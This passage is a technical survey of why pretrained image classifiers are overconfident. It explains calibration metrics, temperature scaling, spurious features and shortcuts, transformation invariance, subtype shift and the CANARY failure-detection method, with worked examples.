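# Spurious features, missing transformation invariance and overconfidence in pretrained image classifiers

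## Confidence, calibration and changes that should not matter

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Nearly every classifier also outputs a score between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as the probability that the label is right, but the score can be far from that probability. A model may label a cow on a beach "camel" with a score of 0.97. If a hospital sends only low-scoring scans to a radiologist, the radiologist will never see a mislabeled scan that scored 0.97.

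Researchers have proposed several causes of overconfidence, two of which concern what the model has learned about images. One is that the model relies on something that accompanies the label in its training images, such as the field behind a cow or a hospital's mark on an X-ray. The other is that the model's answer changes when the image changes in a way that doesn't affect the correct label, such as when someone turns the camera on its side. Experiments are needed to test whether either one explains the overconfidence, but their results are hard to interpret without first defining a few terms that the literature uses inconsistently.

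### From pixels to a probability

A modern classifier works in two stages. In the first, a large neural network called the encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the feature vector. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the list has 2,048 entries. Some entries respond to patterns that a person can name: Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, show one that responds to the ground in a photograph and another that responds to wires. The second stage, the head, is usually a single linear layer. It computes one score per class, called a logit:

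$$z_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, r_j + b_k$$

Here $r_j$ is the $j$-th feature, $w_{kj}$ is its weight for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. If a feature that responds to grass has a positive weight for "cow", grass raises the cow logit whether or not the picture contains a cow.

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the first class, and its confidence is 0.67, the largest of the three probabilities. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities always sum to 1, so when a picture shows something that belongs to none of the classes, the model assigns all of the probability to wrong labels.

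A pretrained encoder has learned from a large dataset before it is used for the task at hand. In the oldest form of pretraining, the dataset is ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and people either use the model as it is or fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller dataset. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) fine-tuned ImageNet networks to classify 200 bird species and 196 kinds of car. Self-supervised encoders learn without labels, for example by producing similar features for two crops of one photograph, and have no classes until someone adds a classification head.

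CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, the user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a cow"), and the logit for each class is the similarity between the picture and that caption, multiplied by a constant learned in training. The caption vectors serve as the weights $w_{kj}$. Many users with little data of their own instead freeze an encoder and train only a new head on top of it. The new head can reweight the existing features, but it cannot add a feature that the encoder doesn't compute.

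### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the frequency with which it is right. Of the predictions it makes at 0.8, 80% should be correct. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

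The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Fifteen of them gave a chance between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight, or 53%. These probabilities were a little too low, which no single forecast could have shown. An image classifier's calibration is likewise a property of the model on a set of images, and it can change with the set. For example, a network can be calibrated on cows in fields but badly overconfident on cows on beaches.

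A reliability diagram plots such a table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one lies below it. The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. The analyst sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

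$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take 100 images. The model is 0.9 confident on 80 of them and 0.6 confident on the other 20.

| Images | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.9 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.08. Mean confidence is 0.84 and overall accuracy is 0.76, so the model is also overconfident by 0.08. The two figures agree only because no bin is underconfident. Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 50 images and gets 40 right, and assigns 0.6 to another 50 and gets 35 right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the model is not overconfident on average, yet the ECE is 0.10. The formula takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so a high ECE alone does not show that a model is overconfident.

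In the table, the model is wrong on 16 of the 80 images it classifies with 0.9 confidence. A perfectly calibrated model would still be wrong on 8 of them. A single confident mistake is therefore not evidence of miscalibration, because calibration depends on the proportion of mistakes among all predictions at that confidence.

ECE also depends on the bins, so two ECE values are comparable only if they use the same binning. If all 100 images of the second example were in one wide bin, the two gaps would cancel and the ECE would drop to zero. Very narrow bins hold few images each, so their accuracies are noisy. Silva Filho and colleagues describe two common choices, bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of images. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width.

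A low ECE does not make a model useful either. With ten equally common classes, a model that picks a label at random and always reports a confidence of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated. For this reason, many studies add the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability vector and the true answer. Silva Filho and colleagues show how it splits into a part for miscalibration and a part for failing to tell classes apart. In their small example of ten instances, these parts are 0.19 and 0.52, which add up to a score of 0.71.

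The standard remedy for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for this purpose. It divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from above become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class doesn't change and the method corrects no errors. The analyst chooses the $T$ that gives the true labels of held-out images the highest likelihood. On the fine-tuned bird classifier of Guo and colleagues, this cut the ECE from 9.19% to 1.85%, but they assumed that the held-out and test images come from the same source. Because the same $T$ applies to every image, it cannot lower the confidence on cows on beaches without also lowering it on cows in fields.

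### Which probability, and for what use

Medical models often report the probability of one fixed class, such as "disease", for every patient, whereas confidence in the sense above is the probability of the predicted class. If the disease score is 0.3, the model predicts "healthy" with a confidence of 0.7. If only 10% of the patients with this score are ill, the disease score is 0.2 too high, but the prediction "healthy" is right 90% of the time, so the model is *under*confident about these patients. A study that finds inflated disease scores has therefore not necessarily found overconfidence.

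With three or more classes, the notions of calibration differ more. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 40 instances in which each class is calibrated on its own, so a class given a probability of 0.4 is the true one 40% of the time. Yet among the 20 instances whose highest probability is 0.4, the prediction is right only 7 times, or 35%. The per-class check combines cases where 0.4 is the highest probability with cases where another class has 0.6, and the errors cancel.

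Requiring the whole probability vector to be calibrated is stricter than requiring it for the top class or for each class separately. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, gives an example in which the top-class and per-class errors are both zero, although a predicted vector of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) goes with true frequencies of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). According to *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), this stricter standard can't feasibly be verified for more than four or five classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. Most work on image classifiers therefore measures only top-class calibration. Choosing top-class over per-class calibration can change which method looks best. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites results in which temperature scaling does better than a method with one scale per class on top-class calibration but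 worse on per-class calibration.

Some users, such as a clinic that wants to pass doubtful scans to a doctor, need wrong predictions to have lower confidence than right ones but don't need the confidence to be a probability. This task is called failure detection and is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) separates it from calibration with a simulation of 10,000 predictions. One model reports its true chance of being right, $q$. A second makes the same predictions but reports $0.9 + 0.1q$, so its confidence never drops below 0.9. The ECE is 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second, but the AUROC is 0.82 for both because ordering the predictions by confidence gives the same ranking.

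Bernhardt and colleagues conclude from this that temperature scaling leaves failure detection unchanged. This is exactly true with two classes but only roughly true with more, because confidence then depends on the logits of all the losing classes. For example, an image with logits (4, 0, 0) has higher confidence than one with (3, 0, −20) at $T = 1$, but lower confidence at $T = 2$. Researchers disagree about whether calibration methods help or hurt failure detection in practice. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) reports a claim by Zhu and colleagues that most of these methods hurt it, because they bring the scores of right and wrong predictions closer together, but argues that suitable methods can help on certain tasks. Either way, better calibration is weak evidence of better failure detection, and vice versa.

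### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

Singla and Feizi call a visual feature *core* if it is always part of the object that the label names, and *spurious* if it is likely to appear alongside the object without being part of it. Fingers are spurious for the class "band aid", and pasture is spurious for "cow". They recall a network that had learned to tell cows from camels but failed on cows on sandy beaches, because most cows in its training set stood on grass. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) adds that a spurious cue may also appear in images of other classes, which makes it dangerous. A feature should still count as core if some photographs don't show it, such as the muzzle of a cow that faces away from the camera.

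Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. The water in the background is spurious if the task is to identify the type of bird from its body, but if the task is to sort birds by habitat, the water is relevant and the plumage is spurious. The survey also distinguishes correlations by origin. Waterbirds are correlated with water in the world because they spend more time near it. If one photographer with a visible signature happened to supply all the waterbird pictures, the signature would predict the label only in that dataset. Adding pictures from other photographers would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

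A spurious feature is a property of the data, while a *shortcut* is a decision rule the model has learned that relies on such a feature. The data can contain a spurious feature that the model hasn't learned to use, so a study has to change the feature in the image and see whether the output changes. Such studies divide images into aligned ones, where the spurious feature points to the true label (a cow on grass), and misaligned ones, where it points to another label (a cow on sand).

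### Transformations, orbits and invariance

Let $y(x)$ be the correct label of an image $x$. A transformation $t$ is label-preserving at $x$ if $y(t(x)) = y(x)$. For example, mirroring a photograph of a dog preserves the label "dog".

Some transformations form a group, which means that each can be undone and that applying any two in a row is equivalent to applying a single one from the group. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are an example. The orbit of an image $x$ is the set of all versions that the group $G$ produces, $\{gx : g \in G\}$, which for these rotations contains up to four pictures. Many changes that matter in practice do not form a group. A crop cannot be undone, and a new viewpoint shows surfaces that the first photograph did not record. Such changes produce a set of transformed copies, but not an orbit.

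A function $\phi$ is invariant under $G$ if

$$\phi(gx) = \phi(x) \quad \text{for all } g \in G \text{ and all images } x.$$

*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) defines invariance for any map $\phi$, so what invariance requires depends on the map chosen. If $\phi$ is the predicted class, the label must never change. If $\phi$ is the whole probability vector, every probability must stay the same too. Invariance of the probability vector implies invariance of the predicted class, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a model that gives "dog" 0.95 upright and 0.55 sideways is invariant in its predicted class but not in its output. Its prediction agreement, the share of transformed copies that receive the same predicted class, would be 100%. Confidence can also stay the same while the class changes. If the upright picture gets "dog"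 at 0.9 and the sideways one "cat" at 0.9, at least one of the two is a confident error, since both pictures have the same correct label. Invariance does not require correctness either, since a model that answers "dog" at 0.99 to every picture is perfectly invariant.

### Where the definitions strain

Rotating a handwritten 6 by 10 degrees leaves it a 6, but eighteen such rotations turn it into a 9. Small rotations of digits therefore preserve the label, but the full group of rotations does not, and the orbit of a 6 contains images with two different labels. A model whose predicted class is invariant under a half-turn must misclassify at least one of the 6 and the 9. Berman and colleagues adopt a taxonomy in which a symmetry is *correct* if the true labels share it, *incorrect* if they conflict with it, and *extrinsic* if the transformation carries an image outside the range of the data.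 Turning a photograph of a cow upside down would usually be extrinsic. The label is still "cow", but people take so few such pictures that an ordinary test set will not reveal how a model handles them.

Suppose a photograph of a dog is scaled down until the dog covers six pixels. The label is unchanged in the sense that the camera was pointed at a dog, but six brown pixels could equally be a cat or a boot. The best possible classifier, one that knew the true frequencies, would spread its probability over all of these. A model whose output stayed the same, still reporting 0.95 on such pictures, would be overconfident. Confidence ought to fall when a transformation destroys evidence, so it makes sense to demand an unchanged output only where the evidence stays intact, that is, where $P(Y \mid t(x)) = P(Y \mid x)$.

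Cropping a photograph of a cow in a field so that only the cow remains preserves the label but removes a spurious feature, the grass. If the model's answer changes, one can correctly describe the failure as either missing invariance to cropping or reliance on the background. Some loss of confidence may even be legitimate, if the animal is blurred and the field really did make "cow" more likely. Most classifiers also resize their input to a fixed number of pixels, so a tight crop enlarges the cow. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of the background has to replace it and keep the animal at the same size and place. Turning the entire photograph on its side is a cleaner test of missing invariance. The cow and the grass are both still there, so a missing background cannot explain a change in the answer.

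## When pretrained classifiers are overconfident, and when they are not

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that then-current image classifiers, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were systematically overconfident, and several later studies agreed. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues reported that newer models were more accurate and better calibrated, and that their calibration suffered less on unfamiliar images. These models included vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a picture into patches and relate each patch to all the others. Convolutional networks like ResNet instead combine small neighborhoods of pixels. Neither finding holds for pretrained classifiers in general. More recent studies have found overconfident, well-calibrated and even underconfident models, depending on their training and the images they receive.

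### Underconfidence on familiar images

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six publicly available ImageNet classifiers: three with older designs (ResNet-50, a ViT and the Swin Transformer) and three with designs from 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the ViT. The newer models' reliability diagrams lay above the diagonal, which means they were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77%.

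Temperature scaling easily corrects this kind of underconfidence. A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, which cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. The ViT's ECE fell less, to 0.021.

Hekler and colleagues then tested the same models on harder images. They used 19 kinds of artificial corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity, and two sets of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new pictures collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs that its makers chose because ResNet-50 misclassifies them. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051, but the ECE of the newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037.

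The gap between accuracy and confidence can shrink for the newer models even when their confidence doesn't fall enough to match their additional errors. Suppose a model is 86% accurate with a mean confidence of 77%, and on harder images these figures fall to 70% and 68%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2 because accuracy fell by 16 points and confidence by only 9. The model moved toward overconfidence, as the older ones did, but it started out underconfident. Hekler and colleagues give the same explanation. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts, whereas some of the other newer models became slightly overconfident.

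Correcting the underconfidence on familiar images also removes this safety margin. If temperature scaling had first raised the model's confidence to 86%, the same drop of 9 points would leave it overconfident by 7. In EVA's case, temperature scaling made ECE worse than no correction by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption. But the newer models still had lower ECEs than the older ones after correction.

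Comparing six models is not enough to determine what makes a classifier underconfident. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes before their final training, whereas ResNet-50 and Swin were trained only on the 1,000-class version, and their training procedures also differed. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularization as possible causes but do not determine which are responsible.

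They did find evidence that architecture is not the main cause of the newer models' behavior under shift. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT models on four medical datasets: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, had the lowest calibration errors on all four. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, ECE rose with the error rate in every model, even though ConvNeXt and BEiT had become better calibrated on corrupted ImageNet images. Good calibration on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that a classifier fine-tuned for clinical use will be well calibrated.

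### Natural shifts and frozen encoders

Artificial fog only partly represents the image changes that occur in real use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied eight tasks with realistic changes between training and test images, such as a different mammography scanner, a different way of staining tissue samples, wildlife cameras in new places, and a move from photographs to other types of image. They trained 420 models, some from random weights and others from large pretrained encoders, including CLIP and the self-supervised DINOv2.

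The fine-tuned models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images and with every calibration method the researchers applied. This fits the 2021 findings better than those from 2017. However, a pretrained model can be better calibrated than one trained from scratch and still be overconfident.

Roschewitz and colleagues also improved calibration under shift by adding a small number of pictures unrelated to the task, such as close-ups of textures, to the held-out images used to fit the temperature or a similar correction. For single models, as opposed to averages over several, this was the most effective strategy they found, whichever correction they fitted. Recent methods designed specifically for shifted data did not necessarily improve much on simpler corrections. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration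 on familiar images. A correction that lowers confidence everywhere would have this effect, since it helps where the model is overconfident and hurts where it was already calibrated.

The 2026 benchmark *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features* tested whether training the head on a frozen encoder with a calibration-aware loss improves on temperature scaling. Across 15 combinations of dataset and model, the best choice depended on the type of encoder. With CLIP features, any gains came from a loss that directly penalizes the gap between confidence and accuracy. With DINOv2 features, the losses gave little reliable improvement over temperature scaling. Convolutional networks pretrained on similar images did best with losses that weight images by the model's confidence or its margin between classes.

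If replacing the head improves calibration, the frozen features cannot have been the only source of the error. They may still have contributed through a shortcut, because a new head can give less weight to a feature that responds to grass. To distinguish a shortcut in the features from a problem in the head alone, a study would have to compare aligned and misaligned images before and after replacing the head.

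### How training alone can inflate confidence

Overconfidence needs neither a shortcut nor a missing invariance. Most classifiers minimize the cross-entropy loss, which for an image with true class $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y].$$

The second expression gives the change in the loss when logit $z_k$ rises slightly, and $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Since $p_y$ never reaches 1, raising the true class's logit and lowering the others always reduces the loss, even after the model has classified every training image correctly.

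Scaling up a model's logits always lowers the loss on training images that it already classifies correctly. Suppose a training image has logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is right. The model's confidence is 0.67 and its loss is 0.41. Tripling the logits leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.95 and cuts the loss to 0.05. If a new image gets the same logits but the second class is right, tripling them raises the confidence in the wrong class from 0.67 to 0.95 and the loss from 1.41 to 3.05. A set of new images that includes some mistakes has a best scale for the logits, and temperature scaling is a method for finding it.

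Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and stopping training early limit this growth. The risk is greatest when the training set is small relative to the encoder. The breast ultrasound dataset that Hekler and colleagues used has 780 images, while ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features. With more features than images, a linear head can usually classify every training image correctly, even if some labels are wrong. After that, larger logits can always reduce the loss further.

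Several training methods change the loss so that ever-higher confidence no longer reduces it. Label smoothing lowers the true class's target slightly below 1 and spreads the difference over the other classes. Roschewitz and colleagues used a smoothing of 0.05, which with ten classes gives targets of 0.955 and 0.005. The loss is then lowest when the true logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.955/0.005) \approx 5.3$, and a larger gap increases it. Entropy regularization penalizes concentrating the probability on few classes. When Roschewitz and colleagues compared training methods, using both together gave the best-calibrated raw probabilities under shift.

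Neither method targets backgrounds or rotations, so this result suggests that some of the overconfidence under shift comes from the loss itself. The same kind of penalty might also explain part of the underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues measured, since they list regularization as a possible cause. However, Roschewitz and colleagues found no need for a special training loss when the final step is a correction such as temperature scaling.

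A linear head can also be very confident about features unlike any in its training data. If the features of an image are $\alpha r$ instead of $r$, the lead of class $m$ over class $k$ becomes

$$z_m - z_k = \alpha\,(w_m - w_k)\cdot r + (b_m - b_k).$$

The lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the confidence of the winning class approaches 1 as the features get larger. The formula does not measure how far $\alpha r$ lies from the features of the training images. With the constants $b$ at zero, tripling the features triples the logits, so the confidence of 0.67 from above again becomes 0.95 without any new evidence for the class.

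The derivation shows that high confidence far from the training data is possible, but not how often it occurs. Pixel values have limits, so real photographs cannot be arbitrarily extreme, and an unfamiliar image need not have large features. Some encoders also fix the length of their feature vectors. CLIP does so when it compares a picture with captions, which bounds the logits, but it multiplies the similarities by a constant that can still turn small differences into high confidence. With a constant of 100 and two captions whose similarities to the picture are 0.30 and 0.25, the logits differ by 5 and the confidence in the first caption is 0.993.

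These causes matter for any experiment on shortcuts or invariance, because a model that is overconfident on cows on beaches may simply have logits that are too large on every image. A study can test this by fitting a temperature on familiar images and checking whether the model is still more overconfident on cows on beaches than on cows in fields. If it is, uniformly inflated logits don't fully explain the overconfidence, and a shortcut is one possible explanation for the rest, but not the only one.

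### New members of a known class

A classifier may be shown a dog of a breed that was absent from its training images. The label "dog" is still correct, the picture is sharp, and the background and camera angle are unaltered. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested how well calibration holds up in this situation. They trained networks to predict broad classes from some of each class's subtypes, then tested the networks on the other subtypes. In their largest experiment, the networks learned 25 broad ImageNet classes from 383 subtypes and were tested on 3,872 new ones. Another experiment used 25 biological orders and held out half of the species in each.

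A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the 25 ImageNet classes was 91.0% accurate on familiar subtypes and 60.7% accurate on new ones. Its mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%, and its ECE rose from 2.5 to 21.7 percentage points. Across all models and all datasets except the biological orders, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points and confidence by at most 16. On the biological orders, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4.

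Confidence also became a worse guide to individual errors. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the AUROC for failure detection dropped from 0.931 to 0.783. Temperature scaling on familiar subtypes only reduced the ECE on new subtypes from 21.7 to 17.8. Fitting the temperature on the new subtypes instead lowered their ECE to between 2 and 5 across the datasets, but it made the model underconfident on familiar subtypes, where the ECE rose to about 10. Using both temperatures requires knowing which images show new subtypes.

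To test whether any loss of accuracy has this effect, Su and colleagues corrupted pictures of familiar subtypes of animals and objects until accuracy fell as much as it had on new subtypes. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted pictures and by 9.9 points on the new subtypes.

For pretrained classifiers this contrast is much weaker. Su and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with a frozen ResNet-50 encoder pretrained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet:

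| Change from familiar to new subtypes | Trained from scratch | Pretrained and frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost (points) | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Confidence lost (points) | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Rise in ECE (points) | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, new subtypes | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, corrupted images | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Pretraining barely reduced the loss of accuracy, but confidence tracked accuracy more closely. The difference between new subtypes and corruption almost disappeared, partly because the pretrained model lost *less* confidence on corrupted images than the one trained from scratch. ECE still rose by 12.8 points. This experiment used only one architecture, so it shows that pretraining can help without fully solving the problem, but it provides little evidence about encoders like CLIP.

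The number of subtypes in training mattered a great deal. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch had seen 117 kinds of dog, and on new kinds it was 96.0% accurate with an ECE of 2.2. It had seen only three kinds of big cat, and on new kinds its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3% with an ECE of 80.6. Because classes differ in other ways too, Su and colleagues also varied the number of subtypes per class while keeping the number of images fixed. Going from one subtype to four reduced the rise in ECE from 30.6 to 22.6 points, so the effect doesn't depend only on the amount of data. Accuracy on new subtypes also rose from 26.1% to 45.8%, so much of the benefit may come from fewer errors rather than more cautious probabilities.

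Large features far from the training data probably don't explain the overconfidence here. In the networks trained from scratch, new subtypes were on average no farther from the centers of the known classes than familiar ones. Training a network only on the label "dog" does little to separate breeds in its features, so a new breed can end up close to the familiar ones. With the pretrained encoder, distance did separate new subtypes from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.453 for the networks trained from scratch.

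Some of these errors may still involve shortcuts, for example if the familiar big cats share a background that the new ones lack. Su and colleagues did not manipulate backgrounds, so their results cannot show whether this happened. The results show that overconfidence on one group of images can persist after temperature scaling when the groups differ only in which subtypes the model saw in training. An experiment that tests cows on beaches therefore has to use the same breeds, or ideally the same cows, on both backgrounds.

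A small ConvNeXt trained from scratch in the study was overconfident even on familiar ImageNet subtypes, with 95.4% confidence and 91.3% accuracy, whereas the larger, pretrained ConvNeXt tested by Hekler and colleagues was underconfident on ImageNet. The tasks and model sizes differ, but a modern architecture evidently does not always prevent overconfidence.

### What a single confidence score can miss

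Confidence may also miss an error because it reduces hundreds of features to one number. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that most small changes in the features leave it almost unchanged. If the predicted class is $m$ and the features change by a small amount $\delta$, then

$$p_m(r + \delta) \approx p_m(r) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = p_m\Bigl(w_m - \sum_k p_k w_k\Bigr).$$

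Only the part of a small feature change $\delta$ that points along $g$ changes the confidence. The ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, has 768 features, so there are 767 independent directions in which a small change leaves the confidence the same. A picture could differ from all correctly classified dog pictures in these directions and still be classified as a dog with confidence 0.95.

The formula also shows why a small change in the features, in any direction, hardly affects a confidence near 1. It can be rewritten as $g = p_m(1 - p_m)(w_m - \bar{w})$, where $\bar{w}$ is the probability-weighted average of the other classes' weights. The factor $p_m(1 - p_m)$ is about 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99, compared with 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5.

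The argument about directions, however, applies only to small changes, because $g$ differs from image to image, as Shin and Kim point out. Any single score, even a perfect one, has flat directions, because the true chance that a prediction is right is also one number. The directions that confidence ignores matter only if they contain information about errors, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

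Their method, CANARY, is designed to extract such information without retraining the model. It takes the features of correctly classified training images and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most, leaving 256 for the ViT-B/16. CANARY then measures how far a new image's features are, in the remaining directions, from those of training images in the predicted class. It converts this distance and the model's confidence to a common scale and combines them, with a weight chosen on ordinary validation images. A prediction gets a low score if the model's confidence is low or the image is unusual for its predicted class.

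Shin and Kim tested CANARY with five pretrained ImageNet classifiers on 77 shifted image sets each, 385 cases in all. They ranked the predictions by score, measured the error rate among the accepted ones at every possible cutoff, and compared the result with the best possible ranking for a model of that accuracy. By this measure, CANARY matched or beat confidence alone in 382 cases. By AUROC, it did so in 379 and never fell short by more than 0.0002.

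The gains were consistent but mostly small. For the ViT-B/16, the average AUROC over the shifted sets rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545. EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network whose confidence ranked errors less well to begin with, gained more, from 0.8318 to 0.8406. It improved most on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, where its AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841. ResNet-50 barely improved on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool it. Its AUROC there rose from 0.554 to 0.556, where 0.5 is chance.

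The ignored directions therefore contain some information about errors, but for most of these models the combined score was little better at detecting errors than confidence alone. The paper's title refers to catching "silent, confident failures", but these measures cover errors at every level of confidence, so they don't show what share of the errors above 0.95, for example, CANARY would catch. They also measure only failure detection, not whether the model is calibrated.

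CANARY cannot catch an error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit, which could matter when a classifier relies on shortcuts. If a photo of a cow on a beach produces features much like those of the camels in the training set, both the classifier's confidence and the features' distance from those of the camels will make "camel" look correct.

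## Which spurious features pretrained classifiers use, and why they learn them

Sand can make a classifier label a cow "camel" only if the encoder computes features that respond to sand and the head gives them weight. Training often produces both, even when the animal alone is enough to determine the label. Researchers have found classifiers that depend on visible things, such as bird feeders and graffiti, and encoders that respond to traces of JPEG compression that people rarely notice. Nearly all of this research measures accuracy or class scores rather than calibration, so it can't show how much overconfidence these features cause.

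### How training selects a shortcut

Labeled photographs don't specify which features a model should use to predict the labels. If most cows in the training set stand on grass, both the animal and the grass predict "cow", and the loss doesn't depend on which of them the model uses. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists several reasons why training often favors the spurious feature. It may be simpler, as grass has much the same color and texture in every picture while cows vary in pose and breed. It may also be less noisy, and so predict the training labels better than the core features do. Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because the survey cites a case in which models learned a shortcut that was no easier to learn than the core feature.

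Networks tend to learn simple features first, and the cross-entropy loss then weakens the pressure to learn the others. Each training image pushes the weights in proportion to $1 - p_y$, the probability that the model assigns to wrong labels. For 100 images from two classes, 95 aligned and 5 misaligned, $p_y$ is 0.5 for each image before training, so the total push toward the core feature is 50. If the model learns to use only the background, its loss is lowest when it assigns 0.95 to the label that the background indicates. Each aligned image then contributes 0.05 and each misaligned one 0.95, for a total of 9.5. The push toward the core feature has fallen by 81%, although the model doesn't use the animal. If the model also memorizes the five misaligned images, perhaps by an odd cloud or fence in each, hardly any push remains.

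A model that learns the core feature may still use the spurious one. Once a linear head classifies every training image correctly, further training mostly makes its weights larger, while their direction approaches that of the *max-margin* classifier. Of all the classifiers that score the correct class at least 1 higher than any other class on every training image, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights.

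A small example shows why the max-margin classifier uses the background. Let the core feature be +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel. The background feature has the same value as the core feature in every training image except one, a cow on sand, where it is −1. That image also has a feature with a value of 2 that represents whatever is unique to it. A head that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to give every image a lead of 1, so its squared weights sum to 1. A second head puts a weight of 2/3 on the core feature and 1/3 on the background. Images whose background matches the core feature still get a lead of 1. The cow on sand gets 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from these two features, and a weight of 1/3 on its unique feature adds the remaining 2/3. The squared weights sum to 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.67, so the max-margin criterion favors the second head over the first. A new cow on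 sand doesn't have the unique feature, so its lead is only 1/3.

With $n$ such exceptions, each with a unique feature, the best background weight in this family of heads is $1/(2+n)$, which shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero.

Real core features are noisier than this, which strengthens the pull of the background. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain the effect by counting the images that a model has to memorize. A model that uses only the spurious feature must memorize the misaligned images. One that uses only the core feature must memorize every image in which noise has made that feature misleading. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the core feature has the wrong sign in about 16% of images. Out of 3,000 images, that makes about 480 to memorize, compared with 300 for the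 spurious feature if 90% of the images are aligned. Memorizing costs weight, and for certain constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, Sagawa and colleagues prove that

$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le c_1 + c_2\, n_{\text{misaligned}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge c_3\, n_{\text{all}}.$$

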